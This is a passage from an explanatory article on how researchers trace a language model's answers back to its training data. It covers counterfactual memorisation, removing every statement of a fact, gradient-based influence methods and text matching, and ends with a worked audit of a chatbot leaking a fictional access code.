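Another 8-billion-parameter model was trained on differently worded versions of the biographies instead of exact copies. At high numbers of repetitions, it answered name-only questions better than the first model. Varied wording therefore seems to make facts easier to retrieve, but it doesn't always help. Models trained on paraphrased exam questions still failed to answer the originals.

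Closed-book tests need a baseline, just as word-for-word tests do. Kirchenbauer's team kept only questions that a strong model couldn't answer without the invented documents. Even so, fine-tuning improved answers about events left out of training almost as much as answers about events included in it. The models may have learned what the invented documents were like in general, or the documents about different events may have overlapped. Someone who only compared scores before and after training would have credited the whole improvement to the facts in the training documents.

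Hubble gets its baseline by inserting biographies at random. It includes or omits all copies of a biography together, so the same questions measure both recall and the effect of including the biography.

### Removing every statement of the fact

To repair the counterfactual score, a researcher has to remove all the documents that state a fact. Let $F$ be the set of those documents, $D$ the full dataset and $A$ the training algorithm. If $Q$ is a model's closed-book accuracy on questions about the fact, the score is

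$$\mathbb{E}[Q(A(D))]-\mathbb{E}[Q(A(D\setminus F))],$$

where $D\setminus F$ is the dataset without those documents.

Training on random subsets of documents can't measure counterfactual memorisation of a common fact, because practically every subset would contain some documents that state it. The researcher has to find those documents and remove them all together. One retrained model can be used to score many facts, provided removing the documents for one fact doesn't affect the others too much.

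Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran the classic experiment of this kind in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They searched 2.1 terabytes of text for documents relevant to particular questions, using software that recognises different names for the same thing. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the question's main subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a relevant document mentions both Dante and Florence.

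BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. In a second set of questions, people who could read a source text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, the collection of web pages. They grouped trivia questions by how many relevant documents each had, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, and chose 100 questions from each group. They then deleted every document relevant to any chosen question, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest.

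The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions with few, because the first had mostly failed to learn those answers. The fact-level counterfactual score therefore tended to rise with the number of relevant documents, as recall did, but the document-level score tends to fall as the number of copies grows. Removing all the relevant documents eliminates this source of disagreement between the counterfactual and extractable scores.

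The size of the effect is less certain. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which could have lowered its accuracy even if the deleted documents had been irrelevant. Kandpal's team tried to account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed, but that doesn't separate the effect of the deletions from the effect of shorter training. A third model trained after random deletions would have separated them. When the team checked by hand 300 documents counted as relevant, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something useful, and 40% had no bearing on it.

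### How much text has to go?

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, included the random deletions. They continued training an English-trained model on Persian text, then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. Each question offered five plausible answers, so random guessing would score 20%. They then repeated the Persian training with different sentences removed.

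| Persian training text | Share removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% |
| No sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| No sentences naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Random sentences removed, keeping any that named a subject or an answer | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| No Persian training | not applicable | 26.0% |

Removing random text made almost no difference, so the drop to 32.4% came from losing sentences about the subjects. Removing only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer caused less than half of that drop. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned many of the facts by connecting separate sentences. For example, one sentence might introduce Einstein and the next might say that he died in Princeton.

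Removing every mention of a subject has the opposite weakness, because it removes much more than one fact. A model that has hardly seen Einstein's name in Persian may fail a question about him for that reason alone. When the team put the names back in neutral sentences, accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. Unfamiliar names therefore don't seem to explain the whole drop, though the repetitive sentences may also have lowered accuracy. The effect of the statements themselves probably lies between the results of the narrow and broad removals.

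Some of the remaining accuracy came from English. After the broad removal, the model correctly answered in Persian 39.9% of the facts it got right in English and 24.4% of the facts it got wrong in English. A full removal would therefore have to cover every language in the training data.

Some of it also came from clues in the questions. When the wrong answers were random places or people instead of plausible ones, the same model scored 42.4% instead of 32.4%. A Persian name, for instance, makes an Iranian birthplace a good guess if the other options are elsewhere. The fact-level counterfactual effect, 14.2 percentage points, is therefore a better measure of how many facts the complete model learned from Persian text than its score of 46.6%.

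Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, found a similar gap between narrow and broad removal in English. They took early checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and chose facts that the models had first learned during the next short stretch of training. They repeated that stretch with the relevant documents replaced.

Replacing documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer lowered accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Replacing documents that mentioned either one suppressed the learning completely, but this affected between 17% and 44% of the documents, compared with at most 4.7% for the narrower replacement. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case. The models had also trained on earlier text, which the team didn't change, so some of the remaining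 accuracy may have come from that text.

Many questions don't have a clear subject and answer to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues used search software to find documents relevant to them. On a set of science questions, replacing the documents that ranked highest in a keyword search lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 89.8% to 48.3%. Replacing those that ranked highest in a neural search, which is meant to match meanings as well as words, lowered it only to 59.4%. A fact-level score therefore depends partly on the quality of the search.

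Even a perfect search of the training documents could miss the source of a fact, because a model can memorise a false statement that it generated itself, which need not appear in any of those documents. Developers often train models further by rewarding good answers that the models generate. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that models became much more likely to recall false facts they had made up during this stage, but barely more likely to recall made-up facts held out of it.

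### How the unit changes the result

The same answer can have a different counterfactual score depending on what the researcher removes from the training data. The table uses invented numbers for a model that answers "Canberra" 98% of the time when asked closed-book for Australia's capital.

| Unit | Text removed | Accuracy without it | Counterfactual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | One exact sentence, wherever it appears | 0.98 | 0.00 |
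| Document | One page | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Duplicate group | One page and all its near-duplicates | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Source | Every page of one encyclopedia | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Fact | Every page that states the fact | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Subject | Every page that mentions Canberra | 0.00 | 0.98 |

All of these scores are correct. The model could produce the fact just as well if it had been trained without any one page, and almost as well without the encyclopedia, because other publishers state the same fact. It could not do so if every page that states or implies the fact were removed. A publisher who wants to know how much its own pages contributed should use the source as the unit, while someone who wants to know whether the model learned the fact from training data at all should use the fact as the unit.

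Accuracy may still be 0.30 after every explicit statement is removed because pages about Australia's parliament or foreign embassies place them in Canberra, and a model could work out the capital from those. The score therefore depends on whether such pages count as stating the fact. It is lower under a strict definition, which leaves them in the data, than under a broad one, which removes them and may bring the score close to 0.98.

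The choice of what to remove matters much less for the footbridge notice. Its reference number appears on only one page, so removing the string, the page, its duplicate group or the fact has the same effect.

### A fact with only one source

Private facts are often like the footbridge notice in that only one record links a person to a detail. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built such links from published medical case reports. They gave each patient an invented identifier, such as ZYRA-4927, and fine-tuned models to supply the diagnosis from the case report and the identifier.

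An ordinary extraction test would use the same prompt. But a model with some medical skill might diagnose the patient from the symptoms, even if it had never seen the record. The team therefore deleted the case report and asked the model for the diagnosis given only the identifier. The identifier doesn't suggest a disease, so any link between the two has to come from training.

A model could still guess a common disease, so the team compared diagnoses from the training data with 897 from cases outside it. They measured how well each of several memorization scores, including the target reference advantage, separated the two groups. On their scale, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect separation.

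After fine-tuning on 20 cases, the average result rose from about 0.3 for a 70-million-parameter model to about 0.8 for models with at least 410 million parameters. With so few cases, a result of up to about 0.26 could arise by chance, so the lower figure is weak evidence. The team stopped training when the models predicted held-out cases best, a common way to limit memorization. With 2,000 training cases, the results stayed low for models with up to 410 million parameters.

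Each of these links is stated in only one document, so deleting that document also deletes the fact. The ordinary counterfactual score therefore works unchanged.

### Recalled or worked out?

In the same team's job applications, an unstated rule with five levels of difficulty set the portal numbers, so it can be hard to tell whether a model recalled a number or inferred it from the rule.

At the easiest level, the number was a code for the type of job followed by the minute in which the applicant applied. The fourth level used

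$$(167m+1103q+1667s) \bmod 10{,}000,$$

where $m$ is the minute, $q$ is the recruiter's queue number, $s$ is a code for where the application came from, and "mod 10,000" means keeping only the last four digits. If $m=42$, $q=7$ and $s=3$, the result is 9736. Changing the queue number to 8 gives 839. Similar applications can therefore have very different portal numbers, which makes the rule hard to learn from examples.

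Two tests help distinguish recalling an answer from working it out. The first gives the model an application it has never seen, so a correct answer must come from applying the rule or from luck. The second gives only the name and application number of someone in the training data, without the details needed for the calculation, so a correct answer is strong evidence of recall.

With the easiest rule, models answered correctly for 30% to 100% of unseen applicants, and larger models did better. None of the models learned the harder rules. With the fourth-level rule and prolonged training, the two larger models (160 million and 1 billion parameters) recalled the exact numbers for 15% to 20% of training applicants. Models trained on the other half of the data recalled none of these numbers, so the counterfactual effect was equal to the recall rate.

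Models tended either to learn the rule or to memorise the numbers. None of the 70 checkpoints the team examined scored above one half on both accuracy for unseen applicants and memorization measured with the target reference advantage.

A correct answer may be memorised even when the prompt contains everything needed to work it out. In another experiment, the team mixed 20 portal-number examples into 2,000 easier ones. After ten passes over the data, models that hadn't learned the harder rules gave 30% to 80% of the correct numbers for these 20 applicants when given their full applications. Models trained without those 20 examples gave none. An observer who saw only the prompts and answers might have concluded that the models were calculating the numbers.

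Researchers could tell recall from inference here because they had written the rule, could remove its inputs from the prompt, and had a second model for comparison. An inferred answer still depended on the training data, since a model that calculated a portal number had learned the rule from other applicants' records, although it probably didn't need any particular record.

A model can use both recall and inference to answer a question about an ordinary fact. For example, it could infer Australia's capital from the locations of the country's parliament and foreign embassies, but it would have to recall those locations first. Each location is a separate fact, with its own set of documents that the model could have learned it from.

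## Which score tells an auditor where an answer came from?

An auditor who asks where a chatbot's answer came from could mean any of five things, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Can this model output this text? | An extraction test |
| Did it learn the text from its training data? | An extraction score above a calibrated threshold |
| Would it have answered the same way without this document? | A comparison of models trained with and without the document |
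| Which documents made the difference? | The counterfactual influence of each document on the answer |
| Did it recall the answer or work it out this time? | Neither score, though other tests give partial evidence |

Even a calibrated extraction test doesn't identify the document that a text came from. The counterfactual score concerns one document, but it measures performance on that document's own text. An auditor usually starts from an answer, which may paraphrase the document or repeat a single detail from it. The auditor therefore needs to know how training on one text affects how well a model predicts another.

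### Influence on a different text

Zhang and colleagues call this effect counterfactual influence. For a training document $x$ and any other text $x'$, it is

$$\operatorname{infl}(x \Rightarrow x') = \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \in S}\big[M(A(S),x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \notin S}\big[M(A(S),x')\big].$$

The influence score, like the memorization score, compares models that trained on $x$ with models that didn't, but the researcher tests them on $x'$ instead of $x$. If $x'$ is $x$ itself, the formula gives the memorization score, so counterfactual memorization is a text's influence on itself. The calculation needs no new models, so the team reused the 400 it had trained on RealNews and tested them on held-out news articles.

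Most held-out articles were barely influenced by any single training document. A few were strongly influenced by one or two documents, which usually shared a lot of text with the article.

| Training document and held-out article | Training document's influence on itself | Its influence on the held-out article |
|---|---|---|
| The same report on an Israeli cave excavation, at web addresses that differ only in "http" and "https" | 0.378 | 0.378 |
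| Almost the same report on a book by the former Pope Benedict, on two websites | 0.165 | 0.121 |
| Two reports of one ice hockey game, with partly shared wording | 0.144 | 0.067 |
| Two reports of a turkey recall, one much more detailed | 0.209 | 0.036 |

An influence of 0.378 means training on the first copy raised accuracy on the second by about 38 percentage points. In the turkey example, the training document has a fairly high memorization score, probably because it lists product codes and package sizes. Those details don't help the model predict an article that leaves them out, so the document's influence on that article is only about a sixth of its memorization score.

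A document with a low memorization score had little influence on any held-out article. But a high score did not guarantee influence, and the largest influences were smaller for documents that scored above 0.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these are low-quality text from which a model learns nothing useful about other documents. The held-out set may also have contained no article on the same subject. An auditor therefore can't find the source of an answer by looking for the most memorised documents.

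Small influences are hard to interpret. The team saw no relationship between the documents in pairs that scored below 0.02. Chance could easily produce such values, because the search covers about two million training documents for each article. If accuracy on an article varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the most extreme of two million random results would be about 0.03. An auditor who simply reports the top-ranked document will therefore name one even if no document influenced the answer.

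The results were weaker for model-generated text. The team calculated how much each training document influenced 24,576 published outputs from Grover, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on RealNews. The largest values were about half as large as those for the held-out articles. Zhang and colleagues point out that the sample of outputs was small, and that Grover had trained on all of RealNews while they examined only part of it. They also measured how well their own small models predicted Grover's outputs and did not retrain Grover itself. A high influence would therefore suggest a source to an auditor, but it would not establish that Grover needed that source.

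### One source or several?

An auditor can compare the influences on an answer to see whether it has one main source. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus and colleagues divide the largest influence on a text by the second largest and call the ratio the influence margin. In their experiment on question-and-answer records, the average margin was 9.1 for unique records, which were influenced mainly by themselves. It was only 1.3 for records with near-duplicates, because another version influenced them almost as much.

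They found the same pattern in unaltered photographs. They trained 1,000 image classifiers on random subsets of 20,000 pictures and looked for low margins among the pictures with above-average self-influence. The picture with the lowest margin had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and a near-identical picture had an influence of 0.6681 on it. An auditor going by influence alone would have no reason to name one of these pictures as the source over the other.

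The margin is meaningful only when the largest influence is clearly above the noise. Influences of 0.009 and 0.001 also give a margin of 9, but both could be noise.

A more serious problem is overdetermination, where several documents are each enough to produce an answer. Like exact copies of a text, these documents can all have leave-one-out scores of zero, even if the model learned the answer only from them. A zero score therefore shows only that the model could have produced the answer after training on the other documents, not that the omitted document wasn't a source.

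Conversely, if page A gives a person's employer and page B gives the employer's address, a model may need both pages to say where the person works. Removing either page from the training data then stops the model from giving the answer, so each page has a leave-one-out score of 1. The table compares the possibilities, assuming that a model either always or never gives the answer.

| What the model needs | Leave-one-out score of A and B | Influence of A and B at $r = 0.5$ | Influence of A and B at $r = 0.25$ |
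|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Either page | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Both pages | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

At $r = 0.5$, half the models are trained on the other page, so each page's influence is 0.5 whether either page is enough to produce the answer or both are needed. A developer who wants to remove the answer therefore can't tell from these scores whether to delete both pages, as the first case requires, or only one, as the second does.

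The auditor can resolve this by sorting the models into those trained on neither page, on A alone, on B alone, and on both. With 400 models and an inclusion rate of 0.25, these groups would contain about 225, 75, 75 and 25 models. But two million documents form about two trillion pairs, so the auditor first needs some other way to find candidate pairs.

Overdetermination also complicates research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), which tests the removal of individual Wikipedia articles, calls a fact specific to an article "unique" if a model retrained without the article gets it wrong, and "inferred" if the retrained model still gets it right. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can properly forget a document and still answer questions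 about it, as long as the remaining data contain the same information. Whether that is acceptable depends on why someone wanted the document removed.

### The average model and the audited model

Counterfactual influence is an average over many training runs, while the auditor wants to explain an answer from one model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two parts of the resulting error. If $f$ is the output of a model trained on some dataset and $\hat f$ is a prediction of it from the data alone, then

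$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f).$$

A better method can reduce the first term. The second term comes from randomness in training, such as the order of the data, and even knowing every document in the dataset would not reduce it.

This randomness is large enough to mislead an auditor. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 50 facts that a fine-tuned model answered correctly, then repeated the fine-tuning on the same data with eight other random seeds. The new models answered 86% of the questions correctly on average. If an auditor removes a document, retrains once and finds an answer gone, that answer might be one of the 14% that disappear anyway. The auditor needs more training runs, because asking the retrained model more questions doesn't fully solve the problem. One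 training run affects all of a model's answers, so their errors are correlated, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out.

Averages can also hide an effect completely. Mlodozeniec and colleagues identify training examples that greatly change the spread of outcomes without necessarily changing the mean. Suppose that every model trained without a document gives a certain answer half the time, and that when the document is included, half the models always give that answer and the other half never do. The document's average influence is zero even though it changed every model's behaviour.

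Ilyas and Engstrom ask how one specific model would have turned out with different training data. They hold the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so only the data can change the result. Their method, MAGIC, works backwards through the training run to calculate how a tiny change in each training example's weight would affect the final model. They tested it on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on instructions, removing a random 1% of the examples at a time. The predicted losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

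MAGIC requires the complete training procedure, which has to respond smoothly to small changes in the data. It also estimates the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the effects of removing each one. This total can be far too low when several examples in the group would each have been enough to produce the answer.

Repeating a training run exactly is also difficult. Nadkarni and colleagues restarted OLMo models from the same state, with the same data in the same order, and got different results each time. They attribute this to small variations that occur when training is spread across many processors.

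### Tracing an answer through gradients

Retraining can test a suspected source, but it's a slow way to find one among billions of documents. Gradient-based methods search for sources using only the finished model. A text's gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that describe how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's loss on that text. If the gradients of a training passage and an answer point in similar directions, training on the passage should make the answer more likely.

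As a toy example, take a model with only two parameters. If the answer's gradient is (2, 1) and passage A's is (4, 2), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10. If passage B's gradient is (−1, 2), the result is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, so training on B should have almost no effect on the answer. The full formula, called an influence function, is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

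where $z$ is the training passage, $z'$ is the answer, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss. The matrix $H$ describes how quickly the gradient itself changes as the parameters move. It is far too large to calculate for a language model, so the practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to an eight-billion-parameter model and all 365 million of its training passages from C4. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, and the stored gradients still took up 87 terabytes. They traced 5,415 facts, such as the country in which a college is located, and compared TrackStar with two ordinary search methods, BM25 and Gecko. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Gecko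 compares numerical summaries of meaning.

The team checked whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact. It also trained the finished model for one more step on each of those passages and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 percentage points |
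| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 percentage points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 percentage points |

Word search was much better at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that make the model more likely to state it. These were often different passages. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, TrackStar gave a high rank to a passage saying that he was born in Amsterdam. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, its top passage was about a professor who shared only his first name. The model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", perhaps because it associated the name with Ethiopia. Some results made no apparent sense. For example, the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded was a podcast listing.

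In larger models and models trained for longer, influential passages were more likely to state the fact. But the extra training step measures what a passage can still add to a finished model, which may differ from what it contributed during training. If a model learned a fact thoroughly from a passage early in training, another step on that passage may add almost nothing.

Two studies from late 2026 used retraining to check what gradient methods find. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that supported particular facts. Removing those sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, from about 20%. The team then traced the facts that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which should be the easiest to trace. At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences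 mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences found by one method mentioned only one half.

Some of these single mentions may have been useful, because a model trained on many mentions of "Paris" is more likely to give it as an answer. Others seem to result from a flaw in the method. About a fifth of the top results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their scoring gives too much weight to a name in a very short text.

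Yu and colleagues tested the rankings on the 50 facts from their random-seed experiment by deleting 11,522 of about 1.56 million training examples and retraining. They compared three ways of choosing which examples to delete, including EK-FAC, a gradient method they had modified.

| Examples deleted | Share of the supporting examples deleted | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts | Fall on other facts of the same type |
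|---|---|---|---|
| All those labelled as stating the facts | 100% | 9 points | 1.1 points |
| The highest-ranked by BM25 | 76% | 15 points | 2.4 points |
| The highest-ranked by modified EK-FAC | 28% | 46 points | 13.9 points |

Deleting every example labelled as stating the facts did less damage than deleting the highly ranked examples, most of which didn't state them. Deleting the highly ranked examples also hurt the model's answers about other facts more, which suggests that part of the reason is that some of them teach a general pattern of answering, such as what sort of word follows "was born in". An answer may depend on such an example, but calling the example its source would be misleading. The labels may also have missed some statements of the facts, and the model had already learned from other text before this fine-tuning.

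The team also tested the effect of redundancy, using invented facts that could have come only from known documents. When each fact had one supporting document, a gradient method called TRAK placed about 90% of these documents at the top of its ranking. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% of them, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Averaging over every token in a document dilutes the signal from the few that relate to the fact. Scoring only the ten most relevant tokens and changing the loss function gave nearly perfect results on simple facts. On a harder task about invented sorting rules, the best method found only 55% of the documents on average.

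*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that LoRIF has extended gradient-based tracing to models with 70 billion parameters by storing gradients more compactly. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start from the answer. They adjust the model towards the generated text and then away from it, and look for training samples whose loss changes. *DebugLM* (2026) argues that tracing after the fact is inherently approximate and becomes unstable when a model has gone through several stages of training, so it proposes training models to make their answers traceable from the start.

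### Matching the words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's answer and searches the training data for its words, without using the model itself. It covers all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the largest OLMo 2 model and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. The search is fast because an index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so the system can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

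For each position in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. It keeps the runs with the least common tokens, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance using BM25. If an answer includes the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a training page with the same words and judge whether the page looks reliable.

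OLMoTrace's developers warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer. The model might have produced the same words after training on other pages, and a common phrase can match a page on an unrelated subject. The lack of a match doesn't rule out a source either, since a paraphrase may share no long run of words with it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code breaks long matches into short ones that many files share. After the renaming, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did for passages longer than 15 tokens.

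Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested whether a method can find the document that best supports an answer, even when other documents look similar. They trained models on invented encyclopedia articles and added decoys on the same topics with the crucial facts removed. Combining text search with evidence from the model's internal activity usually worked better than the best text search alone. Ranking documents this way can be very useful to an auditor, but the document that best supports an answer may not be one the model needed to produce it.

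### Recall or reasoning in a single answer

Both scores describe what models tend to do under certain conditions, so neither shows how a model produced a particular answer. For example, a model might solve a word problem that appeared in its training data. An extraction test can show that the model can recite the published solution, but it may still have done the arithmetic this time. A counterfactual comparison can show that the model would have failed without a certain page, but it may have learned only the method from that page. If the comparison shows no effect, the model may have calculated the answer or recalled it from another copy.

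Changing a question gives some evidence of whether a model recalled its answer or calculated it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this approach for mathematics problems that models sometimes answer correctly without writing out any steps. If a small edit changes the correct answer from 18 to 22 and the model still answers 18, it probably recalled the original answer. If it answers 22, and also answers correctly after a rewording that keeps the meaning the same, it more likely calculated the answer. But a model that calculates the answer to the altered problem may still have recalled the answer to the original, because it can calculate only when it has no stored answer to use.

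Looking inside the model may eventually help. Researchers have found that one direction in a model's internal activity can separate questions that call for reasoning from those that call for facts. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts this finding but asks whether the direction stays the same after further training. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) says it is unclear whether recall and reasoning use shared or separate mechanisms. Even a reliable way to sort questions would not show where an answer came from, because a model can answer a reasoning question from memory.

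### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the engineers' access code at Harrow Fen, a fictional pumping station, and the chatbot replies "5831-QT-07". The code is real and was supposed to be secret.

The auditor first checks the conversation for the code, which requires the full record, including any searches. The code might have been in the user's message, the developer's hidden instructions or a web page the chatbot looked up, in which case the training data may have nothing to do with it. Here the record doesn't contain the code.

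Next, the auditor checks whether the model can repeat the answer without web search. The auditor turns search off and asks the same question in 1,000 new conversations. The code appears in 30 of them, so the model gives it about 3% of the time. This test requires only ordinary access to the chatbot and the ability to turn off search.

A 3% success rate would be remarkable for a random code, but the codes might follow a predictable pattern. To check, the auditor works with the water company to collect the codes of 999 similar stations, all issued after the model's training data ended. If the developer provides token probabilities, the auditor can score each code directly. Otherwise, the auditor can ask for each of the 1,000 codes 200 times, which takes 200,000 queries. A code with a 3% success rate has about a 0.2% chance of never appearing in 200 attempts. The Harrow Fen code appears six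 times, and none of the newer codes appears at all.

The auditor can now claim, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that the model learned the code from its training data. The comparison also makes it unlikely that the model inferred the code, because a rule that produced one station's code should have produced some of the others. The auditor can tell recall from inference here only because the codes are random.

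To find possible sources, the auditor needs a searchable copy of the training data. A search for the code, with and without its hyphens, finds a contractor's maintenance manual and a forum post that quotes it. If the model had paraphrased a source, the auditor would have no distinctive string to search for, and a gradient-based method might work better.

Testing the two pages requires much more from the developer. To rerun part of a model's training, Nadkarni and colleagues needed saved checkpoints, the internal state of the training software at each one, the data in their original order and the full training procedure. Suppose both pages appeared in the last 5% of training. The developer repeats that part with both pages, with each page alone and with neither, five times each, replacing any deleted page with unrelated text of the same length. These 20 short runs take about as much computation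 as training the model once.

| Pages in the training data | Average rate at which the models give the code |
|---|---|
| Manual and forum post | 3.0% |
| Manual only | 2.6% |
| Forum post only | 2.1% |
| Neither | 0.0% |

Removing both the manual and the forum post lowers the rate by the full 3 percentage points, but removing only the manual lowers it by 0.9, and removing only the forum post lowers it by 0.4. Someone who tested the pages one at a time might therefore conclude that neither mattered much. The auditor can report with some confidence that the two pages together account for the answer and that either one is nearly enough, but has no good basis for saying which page the chatbot "used" in the original conversation.

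If the pages had appeared early in training, the developer would have had to repeat almost the whole run 20 times. Realistically, it would have used a substitute for retraining that needs less compute, but most of these are unreliable for single documents. If the developer had given the auditor access only to the chatbot, the auditor could have claimed only that the code came from somewhere in the training data.

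### What a copyright auditor and a safety auditor need

For a copyright auditor, that claim may be enough. If a model can output long passages of a novel, and a matched comparison shows that it learned them from training data, it may not matter which website supplied the copy. A counterfactual test of one copy could mislead, because if hundreds of sites host the same chapter, each site's score will be close to zero. A developer could not use those low scores to show that the model hadn't memorised the novel.

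The auditor would need to know more if the developer had a licence for one copy of the book and had taken another from a pirate site. So would anyone paying rights holders according to how much their work contributed. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions may misidentify the responsible data and lead to unfair payments. Even with perfect measurements, overdetermination would cause a scheme based on leave-one-out scores to pay nothing to two publishers who had each supplied the same necessary information.

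A safety auditor might ask whether the developer could have prevented the Harrow Fen answer by filtering the training data. To find out, the auditor has to retrain the model without everything the proposed filter would catch and see whether it still gives the answer. Extraction can't settle this because it only tests a model that has already trained on everything, and the counterfactual score of a single page only measures the effect of removing that page. If the filter catches technical manuals but misses forum posts, the rate at which the model gives the answer falls only from 3.0% to 2.1%, and anyone who asks a few hundred times will still get the code.

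An access code is an easy case because it has so few sources. Dangerous knowledge about chemistry or computer security may be spread over many documents that each supply part of it. Experiments with ordinary facts suggest that filtering out explicit statements of such knowledge would often fail. Yu and colleagues lowered accuracy by only 9 points when they deleted every example labelled as stating their 50 facts. Oji's and Nadkarni's teams found that removing every mention of a subject works better but takes out far more text.

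A developer could instead filter out the documents that a gradient method ranks as most influential. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, this removed much more of the target knowledge, but the model's score on other facts of the same type also fell by about 14 points. That might be acceptable when removing knowledge about nerve agents if the other facts lost were also about nerve agents, but it would be a bad result if the model became worse at chemistry in general.

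Some safety questions are about a model's habit rather than a piece of information, so there may be no single source document to find. Nadkarni and colleagues studied models that were better at working out whom a pronoun referred to when the person's gender matched the stereotype for their job. They swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned the relevant jobs, rather than deleting the documents, and repeated part of the training. The bias shrank. It came from a pattern across many documents, and the influence of any one of them would probably have been too small to detect.
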